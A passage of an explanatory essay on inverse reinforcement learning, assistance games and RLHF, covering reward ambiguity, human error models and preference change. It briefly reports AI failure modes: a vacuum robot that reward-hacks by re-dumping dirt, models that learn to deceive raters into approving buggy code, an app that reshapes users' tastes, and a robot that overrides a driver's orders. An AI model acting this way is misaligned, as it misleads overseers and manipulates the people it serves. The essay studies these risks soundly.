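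Someone with the same attitude and $10,000,000 in the bank should gamble, because the gamble's average benefit is then 3,313, compared with 3,302 for the certain amount. A reward that depends only on the current step can't represent this unless the state includes the person's wealth. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two such rewards rank all conceivable paths in the same order, the total under one is always a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. So if one reward is money, no other can have totals equal to the square root or the logarithm of the total money. An observer who sees the poorer person refuse the gamble might infer a dislike of gambling, and would then wrongly expect the richer person to refuse it too.

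A single reward may also fail to capture several aims. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can rank policies the same way as a combination of several rewards only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards.

Suppose a parent hands out sweets one at a time to two children and wants the child who gets less to get as much as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of the sweets each child gets, every split is equally good when the weights are equal, and otherwise it is best to give all the sweets to the child with the larger weight. An observer who assumes such a reward and sees each child get half the sweets will infer that the parent doesn't mind who gets the next one. A machine given the inferred reward might then give every sweet to the same child.

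### One reward for many people

An observer who pools data from different people fits one reward to behaviour that several rewards produced. Rawat and Rust explain that economists count differences between people among the additions to the reward that only the person choosing can see. The standard model draws these additions anew for each choice, but many real differences between people persist from one choice to the next.

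Pooling people, like pooling periods, can make strong preferences look like indifference. If half of a group pull lever a 95 per cent of the time and the other half pull it 5 per cent of the time, the pooled figure is 50 per cent. The observer can detect the mistake if the record shows who made each choice, because two choices by the same person match about 90 per cent of the time, and they would match only half the time if each person were indifferent.

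If the record doesn't show who made each choice, a reward fitted to the pooled choices may fit perfectly and still predict wrongly when the options change. Suppose half of a group always choose lever a, and the other half avoid a and choose b and c equally often. The group's pulls are then 50 per cent a, 25 per cent b and 25 per cent c. If someone removes lever c, the softmax formula predicts 67 per cent a and 33 per cent b. But the second half now always choose b, so the actual split is 50–50. The formula's prediction would have been correct for a single Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

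The fitted reward doesn't measure what is best for the group either. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that maximises expected utility and is indifferent between any two prospects that give every member the same expected utility. He proved that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem about several aims extends this result to reinforcement learning. But a reward fitted to pooled choices is generally not a weighted sum of the members' rewards.

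Suppose lever a is worth 0.5 more than lever b to nine people and 20 less to a tenth. At temperature 1, the nine pull lever a 62 per cent of the time and the tenth almost never does. Together, the ten pull it 56 per cent of the time, so the reward fitted to their pooled choices favours lever a by 0.24, while the average of their rewards favours lever b by 1.55. Even that average assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Their choices can't establish this, because doubling both a person's reward and their temperature leaves their behaviour unchanged.

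## What does this mean for learning human values from behaviour?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want and then acts on it. The idea is attractive because goals that people write down often go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt over and over. A robot that learned from people how they like their floors might avoid this, but it would rely on the assumptions of IRL.

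### A narrow aim and an ambitious one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two extremes of value learning in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. A narrow system learns a person's immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious system learns the person's preferences about the distant future well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah describes the ambitious aim as inferring a utility function that is safe to maximise.

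| Problem | Narrow aim | Ambitious aim |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards fit the same behaviour | Harmless if the demonstrator is noisy in the assumed way and the environment stays the same | Serious, because a capable machine changes the environment |
| The observer misdescribes the environment | Errors may cancel, as on the gated road in Nottingham | Errors stop cancelling when conditions change |
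| The person makes the same mistake repeatedly | The machine copies the mistake | The machine may pursue the mistake further than the person could |
| The person's goals change | Engineers can retrain the machine | The machine may hold people to their old goals |
| The data contain few high-stakes choices | Such choices seldom come up | Such choices matter most |

Ambiguity about which reward a person has becomes serious as machines become more capable, because greater ability works like a change of environment. If a machine can only pull levers, pulling lever a serves people with Reward 1 (for pulling lever a) and people with Reward 2 (for being in room X) equally well. If it can also rebuild the building, the right action depends on which reward the person has. Someone with Reward 1 should get more levers to pull, while someone with Reward 2 should get a way into room X that avoids the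 lever.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano thinks that even this problem is wide open.

A machine with the table can do exactly what the person would do without any reward function. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which actions in the table are mistakes, so that it can depart from the table there and follow it elsewhere. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

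Suppose a town council votes against building flats beside the station. The councillors may have underestimated the demand for housing, or they may value the view. Either would explain the vote, but a machine that plans the town for them should propose the flats again only if they underestimated the demand.

Researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that two models can make identical predictions while differing on which actions are mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that this method can even select the wrong model. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy the task is right on 99 days. The correct model, in which they want the final result, could be right on all 100, but it scores worse if a small error makes it wrong on two days.

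Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching a procrastinator, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does the work, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

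Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they can work for designing a city or running a company. He expects fully describing human error to be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might even discover that there is no definite answer to what a person "really" wants.

### Replies to the argument

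Shah lists several ways to continue despite the argument, such as assuming a model of people's errors and hoping it is close enough. Skalse and Abate are doubtful, because no model of people will be fully accurate and IRL is sensitive to small errors in the model. But their theorems concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a model that works well enough for the preferences people actually have.

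Another option is to assume that what people say mostly agrees with what they do, and to set rules for when it doesn't. Shah was optimistic about this approach but knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts.

In a third proposal, the machine first asks people how they would like to live while they work out what they value, then learns their values only from lives of that kind. This replaces a full model of people's errors with the assumption that people can describe good conditions for thinking. That assumption is easier to believe, but people could also be wrong about which conditions help. Someone might ask for complete solitude and then think less clearly.

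People infer each other's goals well, which is puzzling if the problem is so hard. One reader of Shah's survey suggested that we simulate other people using our own brains, which are similar to theirs, and that this acts as a strong prior. As evidence, the reader noted that we have more trouble understanding people whose brains work very differently from ours.

These replies offer some hope, but they don't refute Christiano, because each relies on an assumption about error that doesn't come from the observed behaviour. The simplest alternative is to settle for human-level performance, which needs no error model. But Shah expects that economic incentives would then lead people to use unsafe techniques that exceed human performance.

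### When the person can teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with standard IRL. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers could learn to get coffee for itself after watching someone make it every morning, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. Second, standard IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, so they make coffee efficiently. This is a poor way to teach, because it doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot overheats.

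In cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game, a person and a robot both act and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Only the person knows θ, the numbers that describe their preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49.

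| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone acting alone would make two staples, and the robot would learn that they prefer staples but not that the preference is tiny. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's better choice. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers to expect users to teach rather than act optimally, which breaks the standard IRL assumption that demonstrators are near-optimal.

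In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, a robot using a maximum entropy method learned the rewards significantly better from demonstrations designed to teach than from optimal ones. The optimal demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there.

But a robot that assumes it is being taught can misread someone who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, where both answers are equally likely at first. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed should be 1/3 if the person is ordinary and 0 if the person is a teacher, so a robot that mistakes an ordinary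 person for a teacher will be certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any such cooperative game, it is safer to assume that the person isn't teaching. Let U(person, robot) be the shared payoff. Then

U(teacher, robot expecting no teaching) ≥ U(non-teacher, robot expecting no teaching) ≥ U(non-teacher, robot expecting teaching)

The first inequality holds because the teacher's behaviour is by definition at least as good for that robot as ordinary behaviour. The second holds because the robot that expects no teaching is the best partner for someone who doesn't teach.

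Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path. When people weren't teaching, the robot that expected no teaching identified the dangerous colours more accurately than the robot that expected it. It did at least as well when people were teaching. Milli and Dragan suspect that people differ in how much they teach. Giving the robot a model that predicted the participants better did not improve its inferences, which further supports Christiano's point about prediction.

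### What uncertainty about the reward gains

In an assistance game, a robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to watch, ask and accept corrections. Suppose a builder has swapped the rooms in the lever building, and the robot considers Reward 1 and Reward 2 equally likely. Lever a is worth 1 under Reward 1 and −8 under Reward 2, an average of −3.5. Lever b is worth 0 and 9, an average of 4.5. If the robot acts now, it should pull b. If it can ask first and get a true answer, it will get 1 or 9, an average of 5, so asking improves the average result by 0.5 for both the robot and the person.

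Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to building houses in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Their assistant predicts the person's next actions and the reward, then searches through possible plans. A simulated person completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80 per cent with 158 when working with the assistant. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

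The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that machines can handle uncertainty about complicated goals. But the researchers knew the form of the reward, which was 1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each incorrect one. The training and test goals also came from the same collection of houses, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone wants something the designers never considered.

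Other researchers have made assistance games easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the calculation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. It also drops the requirement that the person be rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

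### How uncertainty fails

Uncertainty about the reward makes a machine cautious only while it can still learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. Shah uses a similar argument to conclude that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of human error, because a machine that has used all the available evidence maximises a single function and faces the original difficulties again.

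The machine also can't infer a reward that its designers left out. If they had included only Reward 1, the machine would have made no query about the swapped rooms. It would have pulled lever a, which is the wrong lever for someone with Reward 2.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders serves that person better on average than one that always obeys, if the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right. For example, if a driver asks for the motorway on 19 mornings and once presses the wrong button, the robot can still take the motorway. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

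The advantage can become a loss if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose the robot thinks that only minutes and tolls matter, and has three routes to choose from:

- 20 minutes and £1
- 25 minutes and £2
- 30 minutes and £3

The driver orders the second route because it passes the sea. That route is exactly halfway between the other two in both time and cost, so it can never be better than both of them, whatever weights the robot gives to minutes and pounds, and the robot would override the order every time.

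In simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than always obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, although each extra feature adds another weight to learn.

They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with the right features and a maximum likelihood estimate nearly always would. If this robot often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. The test would catch the error in the example of the driver who likes the sea. It would miss the error if every coastal road were free and every inland road had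 a toll, because the driver would then look like someone who dislikes tolls.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. If someone's goals depend on memory or conflict with each other, every utility function the robot considers may be wrong. Adding features to these functions would help only if the features included the missing history or conflict.

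### Comparing instead of demonstrating

Developers of language models usually learn from comparisons as well as from examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. The developers fit a reward function to these judgements and train the model to earn a high reward. The usual assumption is that the rater prefers the first option with probability

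exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two options. This looks like the Boltzmann-rational model, but the rater only has to judge the options and doesn't have to produce them. Someone who can't play the violin may still be able to tell which of two violinists is better. A machine can therefore learn to do better than its raters.

Comparisons can also remove ambiguities that demonstrations leave. Suppose people in the original lever building compare short clips, and judge each clip only by the rewards in it:

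| Comparison | Reward 1: prefers the first | Reward 2: prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| Lever a then room X for ever, or lever b then room Y for ever | 73% | 73% |
| Only pulling lever a, or only pulling lever b | 73% | 0.03% |
| One step in room X, or one step in room Y | 50% | 73% |

Comparing the complete paths reveals no more than behaviour did, but comparing the single steps distinguishes the two rewards. Potential shaping adds γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return of a clip of T steps, so comparing clips that start or end in different states can reveal it. Clips that show where a faulty lever led can also help distinguish a reward for pulling the lever from a reward for the outcome. Comparisons can't reveal the reward for anything that no clip shows, and they can reveal the scale of the reward only if the observer knows how noisy the rater is.

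This advantage disappears if raters think beyond the clip. A rater with Reward 2 who sees the two levers may think of the rooms behind them and prefer lever *a* 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the rater judged only the pull will infer Reward 1.

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of these comparisons, so each prompt leaves one number undetermined. This does no harm when the model only has to choose between answers to that prompt. Skalse and colleagues give the general rule. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) the result that someone wants to calculate from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

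f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. For example, ambiguity about the prompt's constant is harmless for choosing an answer, but not for deciding which of two prompts led to the better conversation.

Christiano's problem also arises with comparisons, but it concerns people's judgements instead of their actions. If raters can't tell a correct program from one with a hidden bug, a reward for correct programs and a reward for programs that look correct will fit their judgements equally well. Laidlaw and colleagues cite research showing that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, so the model has an incentive to deceive them. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the assistant's score depends on the true reward rather than approval. That is true within the game, but its designers still have to specify the possible rewards and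 predict how people behave.

### Language models as demonstrators

Researchers can also treat the language model as the demonstrator and try to infer what its training rewarded. The state is the text so far and the action is the next word. Suppose the model follows the maximum causal entropy model, with no discounting and a value of zero at the end of the text. Adding up the formula for matching rewards over a whole answer gives

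total reward = α log π(answer | prompt) + v(prompt)

where v(prompt) is unknown. The observer can therefore compare complete answers to the same prompt, but can't tell which words earned the reward. And the comparison only restates how likely the model is to give each answer.

The model's behaviour before this training also matters, because developers often penalise the model for moving far from it. Suppose the model used to give answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, and now gives each half the time. An observer who ignores the earlier model infers that the two answers have the same reward. If the training penalised changes in the usual way, B's reward is higher by α log 4, or about 1.4α.

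IRL can also train a language model as a judge, as in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The learned reward helped rank answers, but many other rewards would give the same rankings.

### Preferences that the machine changes

A machine that spends time with people can change their preferences as well as discover them. Suppose a listener gets 5 units of enjoyment from an hour of jazz and 3 from an hour of pop. If a music app plays only pop for a month, the listener will come to get 8 units from pop and 1 from jazz.

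If the app's designers count enjoyment by the listener's tastes at the time, the app should spend the month changing them, because 8 is more than 5. It would have the same reason to give people whatever tastes are easiest to please. If the designers count only the original tastes, the app should keep playing jazz, and a similar app would discourage people from developing tastes they would be glad to have. The designers can't tell from behaviour which tastes should count, because the listener chooses jazz before the change and pop after it.

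Most assistance games assume that a person's preferences are fixed, so the assistant can't manipulate them and has no reason to try. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ, the parameters of the person's reward function, as fixed, and Laidlaw and colleagues choose the goal before the game begins.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the person's preference change in every round. They give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Under this guarantee, the person and the assistant together earn, on average over many rounds, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it. They also prove fundamental limits for the case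 where later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

The guarantee also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after each round and that the person follows a particular algorithm. In value learning, nobody observes the reward, and people don't follow a prescribed algorithm.

### Why it works in Google Maps

The best evidence for optimism comes from route planning. Barnes and colleagues' study of Google Maps is the largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. They report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The lower figure matches the relative rise in the share of car trips that the learned reward reproduced exactly, so "quality" here means agreement with the routes people took.

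This success shows that IRL can extract useful preferences from very large amounts of ordinary behaviour. People reveal trade-offs between time, tolls and road types that they might find hard to describe, and nobody has to list them for the algorithm. Many services may need no more value learning than this.

However, the conditions are unusually favourable. People make the same kinds of choices repeatedly, the app recommends routes on the same roads, and engineers can check its predictions against new trips. Drivers can also ignore a bad recommendation. Any reward that produces the right routes is good enough, even one that includes a large bonus for a gate in Nottingham. But a machine that designed new roads would need to know whether drivers liked the gate.

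### Acting without knowing the reward

A machine that can't identify the right reward could plan for the worst case. This protects people from the largest losses, but often leads the machine to do nothing. In the building with the swapped rooms, it would walk away for a guaranteed reward of 0, and the person would miss out on the 1, 9 or 10 that the right lever would have given them.

Another approach is to maximise the learned reward less strongly. Shah describes quantilisers, which rank the actions from some ordinary distribution by expected utility and choose at random from the top few per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the plan with the highest learned reward would be a disaster. A maximiser would always choose it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent would choose it once in 100 times. But the quantiliser would be just as unlikely to choose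 a plan in that group that is far better than the rest. And if the plans are ones that people might have made, the machine gives up much of the chance to do better than people.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when people's preferences are unclear, the machine should protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. In the lever building, it might leave both levers working and let the person pull one. This is sensible when the person can choose well, but it doesn't help someone who keeps choosing badly. The designers also have to decide what counts as protecting someone's choice, since locking a medicine cabinet takes away an option today but may preserve many later.

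A machine can avoid some of these losses by asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF discourages questions, because raters score single responses and a model gets more credit for answering than for asking what the user meant. An assistance game rewards a question if the answer is worth more than the time it takes. In the swapped building the answer was worth at most 0.5, so the machine shouldn't ask if the interruption lowers the person's reward by 1.

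That calculation assumes that the answer is true and that asking doesn't change it. A person may not know what they want, or may say what they think the machine expects. Someone asked the same question every morning may give whichever answer ends the conversation soonest.
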